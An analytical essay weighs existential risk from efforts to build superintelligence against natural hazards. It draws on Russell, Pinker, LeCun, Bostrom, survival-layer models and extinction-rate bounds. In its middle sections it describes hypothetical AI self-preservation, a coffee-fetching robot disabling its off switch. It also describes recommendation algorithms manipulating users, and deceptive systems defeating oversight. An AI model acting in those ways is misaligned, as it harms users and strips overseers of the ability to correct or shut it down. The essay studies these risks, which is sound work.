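# Do hazards from deliberate projects deserve more concern than natural catastrophes?

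## The question and the distinctions it needs

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Some existential dangers are natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which people do not cause. Others come from projects that people deliberately pursue and that could do enormous harm nobody wants. Which kind deserves more concern became a practical question when large, well-funded organisations set out to build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

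People who see little danger in building superintelligent AI sometimes compare it to an unlikely natural catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote the leading AI textbook, lists this comparison among the objections he has met in *The Future of AI*, a set of slides for an introductory AI course at Berkeley. The objection is that we do not worry about "species-ending but highly unlikely possibilities" such as black holes appearing in near-Earth orbit, so we should not worry about superintelligent AI either. Russell replies that if physicists were working to make such black holes, we would ask them whether it was safe.

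Russell does not think much of the objection. On his slide, he lists it near the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. In a 2020 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he used to refute such arguments one by one in his talks, but gave up when the list reached about 28 and was taking too much time from the rest of the talk. He thinks they are a defensive reaction by researchers who have just heard that their work might contribute to the end of the world. His book *Human Compatible* collects some of the worst under the title "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) notes that he attributes all of them to well-known AI researchers.

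The black-hole objection is better than the others it is grouped with. One of its premises is true: people ignore some possibilities that would kill everyone, and are right to. Its other premise, that a catastrophe from AI is very unlikely, has serious defenders. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* dismisses extinction by a rogue AI as "an extremely unlikely scenario" that depends on dubious assumptions about how life, intelligence and society develop. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is a fair warning about the black-hole comparison, because a black hole appearing overhead sounds absurd and makes an AI catastrophe seem more absurd too.

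The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a sharper version in a 2020 conversation with Russell, which the Future of Life Institute published. He criticized reasoning he finds among people who study existential risk. They multiply a tiny probability of extinction by the vast number of descendants that extinction would prevent, and conclude that the risk demands attention now. Pinker objected that the same calculation would justify precautions against any scenario that is not logically impossible, such as the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death.

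Russell's reply also applies directly to toxic gerbils, which nobody is breeding. A black hole that appears by itself and one made in a laboratory could be identical and do the same damage, but the laboratory has a plan and people who can answer questions about it. The reply supports only a demand to ask about safety, and the physicists might turn out to have an excellent answer. It does not settle how far the attempt itself should raise anyone's estimate of the danger.

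Russell has argued the same way elsewhere. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once likened worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, published in 2019, Russell answered that the comparison relies on our sense that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars in the first place. He wrote that huge resources were already going into AI "with very little thought devoted to what happens if we succeed", so a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what to breathe there. His slides for a 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, already include a one-line version of this answer, which refers to spending billions on the move.

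### Four sources of catastrophe

"Natural" and "man-made" are too coarse for this argument, because people can cause disasters in quite different ways. It helps to separate four sources of disaster.

Natural events come about whatever people do. The standard example is an asteroid on a collision course with Earth.

By-products of ordinary activity build up even when everything works as intended. The climate warms because billions of people burn fuel to heat houses and move goods, and there is no single team whose plans an outsider could inspect.

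Accidents in pursuit of a goal happen when a particular group, trying to achieve something, causes harm that was not part of its aim. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice, for pest control, and accidentally created a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones.

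Intended harm, finally, is what happens when somebody uses a weapon for its purpose, as in a nuclear attack on a city.

The phrase "hazard of a deliberate project" refers to accidental harm caused by people pursuing some other goal. Russell's reply concerns this kind of hazard, and this is the kind whose importance is to be compared with that of natural hazards. The reply fits by-products less well, because it assumes there is somebody who could be asked about safety. It does not fit intended harm at all, since there is no point in asking an attacker whether the attack is safe.

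A hazard can fall under more than one heading over its lifetime, so it is worth asking at each stage what the people involved are trying to do. The mousepox researchers published their work in the open literature, and Bostrom reports a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, so someone else could use one laboratory's accidental result to make a weapon. States build nuclear arsenals to threaten deliberate harm, but putting the missiles on hair-trigger alert creates a risk of accidental war. Bostrom adds that a state may even find it advantageous to make its own control systems risky, because leaving something to chance can make a threat more frightening.

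### Where the split between natural and man-made risk came from

Bostrom's paper is an early and influential source for the division between natural and man-made existential risk. He sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. He defines an existential risk, which has global scope and what he calls terminal intensity, as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, a new dark age and moderate global warming fall outside the definition, however terrible, because humanity could recover from them.

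He thought that, by this definition, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the extremely rare impact of a species-destroying comet or asteroid, and certainly none that anybody could have done anything about. He considered the first detonation of an atomic bomb the first man-made existential risk, because there was concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

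We now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, in his view, a risk exists whenever there is some probability of disaster given what people know, even if it later turns out that there was never any objective chance of one. Decisions have to rest on this subjective probability, since it is the only kind available when they are made. This matters for the black-hole exchange, because asking physicists whether their work is safe makes sense precisely when the answer could be a firm yes that nobody has yet worked out.

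Bostrom's rough ranking of the ways humanity could suddenly end complicates using the paper to support Russell. He offers it as a basis for discussion and puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. He ranks accidents with nanotechnology lower because he thought responsible engineering could in principle make them extremely improbable. So a good part of what he feared from technology was intended harm. Showing that man-made risk exceeds natural risk therefore doesn't show that the risk from accidents in pursuit of a goal does, since the man-made total includes war and terrorism.

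The other complication is that, on a literal reading, "Earth-originating intelligent life" would survive if a superintelligence killed every human being, because the superintelligence would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Bostrom plainly does not read the phrase that way, since he classifies the scenario as extinction. But some people have welcomed such a handover. Russell, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, mentions the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who suggested that humanity's preservation may matter less once it has created higher intelligences. Defining existential catastrophe in terms of humanity avoids the ambiguity, because human extinction would then count even if machines carried on.

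### Superintelligence and alignment

The usual definition of superintelligence is also Bostrom's. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, quotes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Critics such as Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, have argued that "smarter than humans" is an empty phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's standard, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive because we allow them to.

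Pinker raises a different doubt, which is harder to answer. He says that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and the sentence would read the same, because the speaker imagines a solved problem and supposes a machine able to solve it. This is a good objection to loose claims about what such a system could do, and anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would cure cancer or seize power should explain how. But the definition still has content, because one can test whether a system outperforms people at a given intellectual task.

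Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. In his 2017 slides, Russell describes misalignment as AI that is "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". His usual example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that this included his food and his daughter. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligence is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

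These terms let us place superintelligence among the four sources. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne observe in *AI Safety* that an AI catastrophe could be intentional or accidental, the result of misuse or of misalignment. Misuse, in which a malicious group uses an AI system for its own ends, is a form of intended harm, and Russell notes that AI shares this problem with synthetic biology and nuclear fission. Misalignment is the hazard of a deliberate project, but it is an odd sort of accident. While a chemical plant explodes because something in it failed, a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous because its builders had succeeded in making it as capable as they hoped. Russell likes to ask his colleagues "What if we succeed?" for this reason.

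### Three meanings of "more concern"

Saying that one hazard deserves more concern than another can mean that it is more likely to happen, that it is morally worse to cause or allow, or that further effort against it would do more good. People switch between these meanings, though each requires a different kind of evidence.

Likelihood means probability over a given period. For natural hazards, the geological record and the long survival of our species are evidence that the yearly probability is low. No such record exists for something that nobody has built before. Bostrom argues that we can't manage existential risks in general by trial and error, because the first error is final, and that most of the serious ones have no precedent.

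The moral question remains even when the probabilities are equal. Suppose an asteroid and a physics experiment each had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone next year. The expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die, would be the same. Many people would still say the experimenters do something wrong if they go ahead, whereas the asteroid wrongs nobody, and a government that fails to look for asteroids has at most neglected a duty to protect. Others hold that only the outcome matters, and geological data cannot settle this disagreement.

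The good that further effort can do depends partly on how likely a hazard is and partly on how much effort can change it. Bostrom says that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and our actions can make that probability significantly larger or smaller. A natural hazard can be very serious by this standard. Russell imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He says the world would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody can tell in advance how long a solution will take. That asteroid would deserve more effort than almost any laboratory hazard, even though nobody is trying to bring it here. Conversely, a hazard that nobody can influence may be a poor place to spend money even if it is more likely than a laboratory accident.

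Effort can also do harm, and Pinker and Russell disagree about this as well as about probabilities. Pinker thinks that talk of existential risk absorbs clever people who could be doing something useful and leads societies to abandon helpful technologies. His main example is nuclear power. Accidents that killed few people, or far fewer than fossil fuels do, frightened countries away from an energy source that would have helped with climate change. Russell thinks the industry lost its future because of Chernobyl, which happened because people had given too little thought to what could go wrong. Both could be right about nuclear power, since a disaster can be preventable and the reaction to it excessive. But for a hazard that could end humanity, too little fear is a far worse error than too much, because too much would deprive people of a technology's benefits, possibly for decades, while too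 little could leave nobody to learn from the accident.

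## Why trying to bring something about changes the risk

Russell gives his black-hole reply in a line or two and leaves the reader to fill in the steps. They are roughly these:

1. The rarity of an event in nature shows how often it happens when nobody is trying to make it happen.
2. When capable, well-funded people try to make something happen, it becomes more likely, provided it is possible at all.
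3. Capable, well-funded people are trying to build superintelligence.
4. So the fact that superintelligence has never appeared by itself tells us little about whether it will appear.
5. Superintelligence would be dangerous if it appeared.
6. So we cannot dismiss the danger by comparing it with rare natural events, and it is reasonable to ask the builders whether their work is safe.

Few people dispute that the effort is real. Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that the field's long-standing goal is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". The claim that superintelligence would be dangerous is more doubtful, because the black-hole comparison does not support it. A black hole near Earth would obviously kill us, so the only doubt is whether one will appear. Many sceptics about superintelligence accept that somebody may build it but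 doubt that it would hurt us.

In a 2020 conversation that the Future of Life Institute published, Pinker said that a lot of money is going into AI, but not into machines that have the single task of curing cancer and the power to kidnap people. This is a fair answer to Russell. Developers are trying to build superintelligence, but they are not trying to cause a catastrophe, so Russell needs a separate reason to think that superintelligence could cause one.

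### Why success is the dangerous part

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and a machine finds the best way to achieve it. He argues that outside a laboratory or a board game, there is very little chance of writing down everything we care about. A capable machine will then pursue an incomplete objective at the expense of whatever we left out. He told Pinker that no list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody is thinking of changing it, yet many people would be upset if somebody turned it orange with pink stripes. He added that, under fairly general mathematical conditions, an optimiser will push whatever its objective omits to extreme values, since this helps it do better on what the objective includes.

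For example, suppose a machine divides 100 units of a resource between *a*, which is in its objective, and *b*, which people also need but left out of the objective. Suppose also that the real value to people is *a* × *b*. At the start *a* is 10 and *b* is 90, so the value is 900. A mediocre machine raises *a* to 50, and the value rises to 2,500. A better machine raises *a* to 90, and the value falls back to 900. A perfect one puts all 100 units into *a*, and the value falls to zero. Each machine does better than the last by its own objective, so good results from a weak system are poor evidence that a strong system with the same objective will also produce good results.

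Russell's real-world case is social media. Companies set their algorithms to maximise click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see. An algorithm can do this by learning what people want, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell wrote on one of his slides, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" A more capable algorithm does more damage here unless its objective improves too, whereas with most technology, such as bridges, more skill makes things safer.

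A machine with a goal may have a reason to stop people turning it off. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Pinker thinks this is a fallacy. He points out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee that stings dies for the good of its colony. But an iPhone does not choose actions by predicting their effects, and the bee's death serves the end for which evolution shaped it. Russell claims only that staying switched on will usually help a system that does plan, whatever its goal is.

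This does not mean that success is dangerous under every design. On slides from 2023, Russell wrote "Better AI => better outcomes" about a different kind of machine, which aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as evidence of them. If a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine can infer that it was probably about to do something unwelcome, so it has a reason to let the person press the switch. Russell admits that this design also has problems, because human preferences change and a machine could steer them towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

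Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, don't fit neatly into either design. Their training begins with imitating human text, and nobody writes down a full objective for them. In his 2023 slides, Russell points out that people with goals produced that text, and asks whether the models form internal goals as a result. If they do, training could give them the wrong objective without anyone having specified it, and the people in charge might not know what it was.

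In *If We Succeed*, Russell writes that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". Two years earlier, he had told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He thought we would probably get early warnings and then either restrict further development or find a way to make it safe. The two statements are compatible because the first describes what happens if developers keep their present methods, and the second is a forecast that they won't. On that forecast, the danger depends on how people respond to warnings, including warnings like his own.

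### Mars and the asteroid of 2069

Russell's other two comparisons show different things from the black hole, though they are easy to confuse with it. He reads Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars as claiming that the danger is far off, that it would be easy to manage, and that nobody would attempt what causes it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, quotes his answer when discussing people who think it is too soon to worry. But his image of colonists arriving with nothing to breathe mainly answers the claim that nobody would try.

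Russell's Mars comparison also shows that one can spot a fatal gap in a plan without knowing the launch date or the design of the rocket. Colonists will need air whatever the details, and Russell thinks a correct objective is just as indispensable to AI. But the comparison makes his case look stronger than it is in two ways. First, everybody agrees that people need air, whereas his critics deny that engineers would leave out anything so important. Second, if the first crew suffocated, everyone else would stay on Earth. The plan endangers humanity only if everyone goes at once, so the comparison assumes that there will be no small AI failures to learn from.

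A danger being far off is not enough reason to delay preparing for it, because preparation might take longer than the time left. In 2019, Russell wrote about an imaginary asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, fifty years later. If a way to deflect it might take anything from 10 to 60 years to develop, even starting at once might not be enough.

This holds for any hazard, whether or not anybody is trying to cause it. The asteroid would be easier to plan for than general-purpose AI, because astronomers could calculate the date of impact, and that date would not change while engineers worked. *If We Succeed* quotes John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI, who guessed in 1977 that general-purpose AI would take "five to 500 years". Research also shortens the wait, including some of the research that might teach us to control such a system.

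The computer scientist Michael Littman has objected that one cannot prepare for something so poorly understood. In an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, he compared proposing specific safety mechanisms now to trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They answer that researchers have published plenty of safety work without a superintelligence to experiment on, and that they can already study existing AI. This answer has become stronger as AI has improved, but methods that work on today's systems may still fail on much more capable ones.

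### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell likes to answer people who think nobody will ever build superintelligence with a story about nuclear physics, which he also includes in the *Scientific American* article. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in *The Times* the next morning. It annoyed him, and the same day he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron would set off a reaction that released more neutrons, so the process would sustain itself and give out energy with little put in.

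The story usually leaves out how much was still missing. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no material that would sustain one. He wanted to test all 92 known elements but could not raise the estimated $8,000. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that makes a chain reaction practical. The first working reactor, which he helped create, came only in December 1942, nine years after his idea. Rutherford was also less wrong than the story suggests. He called bombarding atoms with protons a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy, and he was right about that method.

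Even in its simple form, the story shows only that an eminent expert can be confidently wrong. To judge how reliable experts are when they call something impossible, we would also need to count the cases where they were right, and few people tell stories about those. Experts also often expect advances too soon. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote that machines would "in a visible future" handle the full range of problems that human minds do. Nearly seventy years have passed since then, which is longer than that phrase suggests.

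The anecdote is better evidence that forecasts about a human project can change what people attempt than it is for Russell's own point. Rutherford's dismissal helped provoke the idea that refuted it. Such forecasts can discourage some people and goad others, whereas an asteroid follows the same course whatever astronomers predict. This is one reason the probabilities of hazards from human projects are harder to estimate than those of natural catastrophes.

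### How small the probabilities would have to be

It helps to separate the chance that people build superintelligence from the danger once they have:

**P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built)**

P(built) is the probability that somebody builds superintelligence within some period, say the next hundred years. P(catastrophe if built) is the probability that an existential catastrophe follows. The formula leaves out any harm from failed attempts, so it may understate the project's total risk.

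Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will succeed this century, and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if they do. Both figures are invented, and many people in the debate would consider them too low. Multiplying them gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 10,000.

Whether that is more or less than the natural risk depends on the background extinction rate, the yearly probability that humanity dies out from natural causes alone. If that rate were one in a million, the natural risk over a century would also be about 1 in 10,000. If it were one in ten million, the project would be ten times riskier than nature. To make the two risks equal again, the sceptic would have to cut the chance of success from 10% to 1%, or the chance of catastrophe after success from 0.1% to 0.01%. Even at the one-in-a-million rate, somebody who thinks success is as likely as not would have to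 put the chance of catastrophe after success at no more than 1 in 5,000 to conclude that the project is no riskier than nature.

The sceptic also has to be sure of the low figures. If a sceptic is 90% confident that the danger after success is 0.1%, but allows a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 10%, the average danger is about 1.1%. The overall risk then rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the sceptic is mistaken. Pinker's complaint about tiny probabilities and vast numbers of descendants does not apply here, because the calculation does not count descendants and a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about an untested technology is not tiny. These figures are only illustrative, however, and show no more than what a low estimate commits a person to.

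### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify four main ways humanity might get through the next few thousand years without AI destroying it. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody builds extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. Under alignment, such systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy us. Under oversight, some systems have goals that do give them a reason to destroy us, but we reliably detect and disable them.

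They treat the four as layers of protection. Catastrophe happens only if every layer fails, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the layers before it have failed. Someone might give oversight an even chance of working in general, but if alignment has failed because the systems are good at deceiving us, oversight is probably less likely to work too. Multiplying the chances as though they were independent would therefore understate the risk.

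The technical and cultural plateaus determine P(built), while alignment and oversight determine P(catastrophe if built). The paper calculates the risk implied by several imaginary people's views, and splitting each figure into these two probabilities shows where they disagree.

| Imaginary forecaster | P(built) | P(catastrophe if built) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (each layer 90% likely to work) | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
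| Moderate optimist (each layer 50%) | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan (10%, 20%, 50%, 40%) | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan (5%, 30%, 20%, 10%) | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist (each layer 10%) | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times higher. Another imaginary person, who is unsure, gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. The resulting risk runs from about 32% to 81%, although the paper puts the lower end at 24%. Differences of opinion that may not seem very remarkable individually can therefore produce large disagreements about the overall risk.

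Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident, because each layer faces a serious difficulty. For a technical plateau to protect us, AI progress would have to stall despite enormous investment, and perhaps despite AI systems that speed up the improvement of AI. It might also have to stall early, since millions of merely human-level systems in charge of economies and weapons could be enough to threaten us. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though every country and company could gain by breaking it. For alignment to protect us, an AI system would only need to be indifferent to us, but an indifferent system might still compete with us for resources. If it flew off into space and left us alone, its makers would go back to work on one they could use. Oversight would have to be nearly perfect for as long as dangerous systems existed, but every safeguard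 has some fallible part, such as a tired operator or a switch that sticks.

They conclude that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a plateau of one kind or the other saves us. To keep the total risk to 5% or less, alignment and oversight together must then have at least a 75% chance of saving us if the plateaus fail. To reduce the risk to the sceptic's 1 in 10,000, that chance would have to be 99.95%.

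These figures cover thousands of years, so a comparison with natural hazards has to add up the natural risk over a similar period. A natural risk of one in a million per year comes to about 0.3% over three thousand years. At that rate, the strong optimist would rank AI well below nature, and everyone else in the table would rank it well above. The paper's definition of "destruction" is also broader than extinction, because it includes humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices. The four layers may not cover every way to survive, and adding another could only lower the total risk, though a weak layer would not lower it much.

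Sceptics sometimes multiply probabilities to argue that a risk is small. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report the objection that AI becomes an existential risk only through a long series of ifs, and that the failure of any one "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI is already harmful and that its dangers grow with its sophistication. This doesn't answer the objection, because present harms do not show that all the later ifs will come true. A better reply is that the number of steps matters less than how likely each one is. Five steps with a 10% chance each give 1 in 100,000, but five steps with a 90% chance each give 59%. When people are working hard to complete the early steps, 10% may be much too low an estimate for those steps.

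### Will the project fail?

The easiest way to resist Russell's conclusion is to doubt that anyone will succeed, as Pinker did. Russell had said that no test could anticipate everything a powerful system might do in the world. Pinker replied that if the world is so complicated, the machine will not be able to predict it either. It will have to learn by experiment, only as fast as physical experiments allow, and will make mistakes as people do. Russell agreed that the idea of a machine foreseeing a person's life a hundred years ahead is nonsense, but denied that a machine would need such powers to have global consequences. He gave the example of the fossil fuel industry, which has pursued a bad objective with great success without being able to see the future.

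Doubting that present methods will work is a weaker objection than doubting that the goal can be reached. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation about a proposal to halt the training of the most powerful systems, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained why he did not think large language models would scale up to general intelligence. Even if he is right, researchers could still get there by another route. Rapid progress since then has also made his view harder to defend. In response to the claim that superhuman AI is impossible in principle, Russell asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He finds it odd that AI researchers defend their field by predicting its failure, and says we cannot protect ourselves by "betting against human ingenuity".

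Effort can raise the chance of something only if it is possible. People have tried for centuries to build perpetual-motion machines, but their efforts give us no reason to worry about what would happen if they succeeded, because the laws of thermodynamics rule such machines out. If there is one chance in a billion that physics allows a device, no amount of spending can raise the chance of building it above one in a billion. But no known law forbids a machine more capable than a person, and the human brain shows that matter can be arranged to think at least as well as we do.

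Funding for a project is modest evidence that its goal is achievable, since investors usually look into whether it can work. But alchemy also attracted clever people and wealthy patrons, and it failed. It matters more whether the project keeps passing intermediate tests, which perpetual motion projects have never done.

### Will the makers take care?

Pinker and LeCun accept that people are trying to build very capable AI and argue that the same people will want it to be safe. Car engineers include brakes and a steering wheel without needing a warning against cars that only go fast. Pinker quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because "They just call it building bridges." LeCun made the point more bluntly in a Facebook argument covered by The Next Web (2019). According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio,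 Zador, and More*, he said that the danger belongs to a fantasy world where people can design superintelligent machines yet give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

A serious objection to worrying more about deliberate projects is that their designers try to make them harmless. Natural hazards such as asteroids have no designers to do this. The makers of a superintelligence would also have a strong motive for care, because a catastrophe they caused would kill them too.

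In the same argument, which Russell later described to Pinker, LeCun told him that only somebody very stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it all over the world. Russell asked whether he meant something like optimising click-through. LeCun said that Facebook had given that up years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

So a sophisticated company did what LeCun had said only a very stupid one would do. But it noticed its mistake and changed course, which is how Pinker expects engineering to work. Whether the story is alarming or reassuring depends on whether there would be time to correct a much more powerful system. Russell thinks the mistake could be too large to fix.

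Pinker wants developers to test "the living daylights out of" a system before giving it control of anything. Russell agrees but doubts that tests can establish much. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in its arithmetic. Testers of an AI that acts in the world would have to check its effects as well as its program, and those effects depend on how everyone else reacts. Russell also points to Fukushima, where a technically advanced industry that cared about safety still had a nuclear disaster.

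Safety precautions take money and time, and a developer may take too few of them for ordinary economic reasons. Russell once put some trust in commercial incentives, writing in 2016 that if a single domestic robot cooked the family cat for dinner, the whole industry would be out of business. The argument is persuasive for failures of that size, because customers would see what had happened, know whom to blame and stop buying robots. After an existential catastrophe there would be no customers, so they could respond only to smaller failures that came before it. David Krueger, an AI researcher, calls protection from existential risk a common good, which companies will provide too little of because most of the benefit goes to other people.

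Competition weakens care further. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), Russell says that the unnamed head of one of the largest AI companies was frightened of what a machine might do, but felt unable to slow down because rivals would overtake the company. We have only Russell's account, but the reasoning is easy to follow. A company that stops on its own gives up its profits and may reduce the danger very little, since the others carry on. The people running each company can therefore be intelligent and want to survive, and still make a choice that adds to the risk for all of them.

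### Prevention is deliberate too

If effort makes an outcome more likely, effort to prevent a catastrophe should make it less likely. Russell's argument counts the money spent on building AI, and a critic can fairly ask him to count safety research, regulation and public pressure as well. His 2019 claim that very little thought was going into what happens if we succeed was about the balance of effort at the time, which can change.

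The balance between building AI and making it safe matters more than the fact that people are working on both. Russell told TIME that what matters is whether general-purpose AI or a way to make it safe comes first, and that it had come to seem much more likely that the AI would. Even an excellent safety method may be useless if it arrives ten years late. Astronomers who look for asteroids don't face this kind of race, because nobody is working to bring about an impact.

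Relying on prevention as a reason not to worry can also be self-defeating. Pinker has written that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will take care of serious risks from AI. Russell answered that this culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out how things might fail and finding ways to prevent it. If everyone stopped doing that because they shared Pinker's confidence, the confidence would no longer be justified.

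Preventing one accident can remove a protection against another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, and nobody sees a reason to halt further development. Ten years later, a stronger system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned the research. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using the accidents and near misses that occur anyway to make a ban more likely, but they do not conclude that we should let accidents happen, since the harm would be real and a ban uncertain. Past disasters have had mixed effects on the technologies involved. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars are still getting bigger even though they kill more than a million people a year.

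### What intention tells us about probability

Intending to bring something about changes the odds only by directing effort towards it and sustaining that effort after failures. A research team whose design fails can find out why and build another, whereas an asteroid that misses Earth does not make a later impact more likely. The natural frequency of an event is therefore a poor guide to its frequency once competent people are pursuing it, and a series of failed attempts is less reassuring than a series of asteroid misses.

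People in a weapons programme work towards both the device and the damage it can do, whereas people in a project like superintelligence work towards the device and, to some extent, against the damage. Trying to build superintelligence therefore raises P(built) and may lower P(catastrophe if built), and the black-hole reply doesn't show which effect is larger. If the makers' care reduced the danger after success by a factor of a thousand, it could outweigh a large increase in the chance of success. Russell doubts that care will achieve so much, for reasons that concern objectives, testing and competition and don't depend on the black-hole comparison.

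A hazard can be serious even if nobody intends it. Nobody is trying to warm the planet, for example, and it is warming. So the fact that people are trying to build superintelligence isn't enough to rank it above every natural hazard, though it does remove one reason for ranking it below them. Anyone who still ranks it lower has to defend two low probabilities.

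## What the natural record shows

Anyone who ranks superintelligence below natural hazards needs some idea of how dangerous nature is. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can measure its background extinction rate by counting past extinctions. Adding up the estimated chance that each known natural hazard kills everyone would leave out any hazard that nobody has discovered yet. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start instead from how long humans have already survived, which depends on both known and unknown hazards.

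### From survival to an upper bound

If the natural risk were high, our ancestors would probably have died out long ago. To make this precise, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that the risk is the same every year, which fits the fossil record of many kinds of organism well. If the yearly rate is *μ*, the probability of surviving for *t* years is:

**P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)**

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If *μ* were 1 in 10,000, then over 200,000 years *μt* would be 20 and the chance of survival would be about 1 in 485 million. If *μ* were one in a million, *μt* would be 0.2 and the chance of survival would be about 82%. Since humans did survive, the second rate is far more credible than the first.

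An upper bound is a figure that the true risk does not exceed, given the assumptions. To set one, we have to decide how unlikely survival must be at a given rate before we reject that rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use several standards. They reject only rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long under the most cautious standard, and any rate that would have given it less than a one-in-ten chance under the loosest. (Strictly, they compare each rate with a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, but this makes hardly any difference because survival is almost certain at that rate.) Setting the survival probability, e^(−μt), to one in ten gives *μ* = 2.3/*t*, and setting it to one in a million gives *μ* = 13.8/*t*. The yearly bound then depends on when we start counting.

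| Starting point | Years survived | Bound, one-in-ten standard | Bound, one-in-a-million standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

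Such small yearly risks are almost exactly 100 times larger over a century. A bound of 1 in 14,000 a year is therefore about 0.7% a century, 1 in 87,000 is about 0.1%, and 1 in 870,000 is about 0.01%. The 0.7% bound is close to certain if the assumptions hold. The other two both use the one-in-ten standard and differ tenfold only because their starting dates differ. Someone who began by treating every rate as equally likely would still think there was a 10% chance that the true rate is above a one-in-ten bound.

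These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. If the natural risk were a thousand times lower than the bound, two hundred thousand years of survival would be even less surprising. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but if the rate has varied, it still gives a bound on the average. That past average would understate the current risk if the present is unusually dangerous.

The bound of 1 in 870,000 needs the most caution. It is based on counting the genus *Homo*'s two million years of survival as our own, although several species of that genus died out in that time. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. A genus with several species may be harder to wipe out than a single species.

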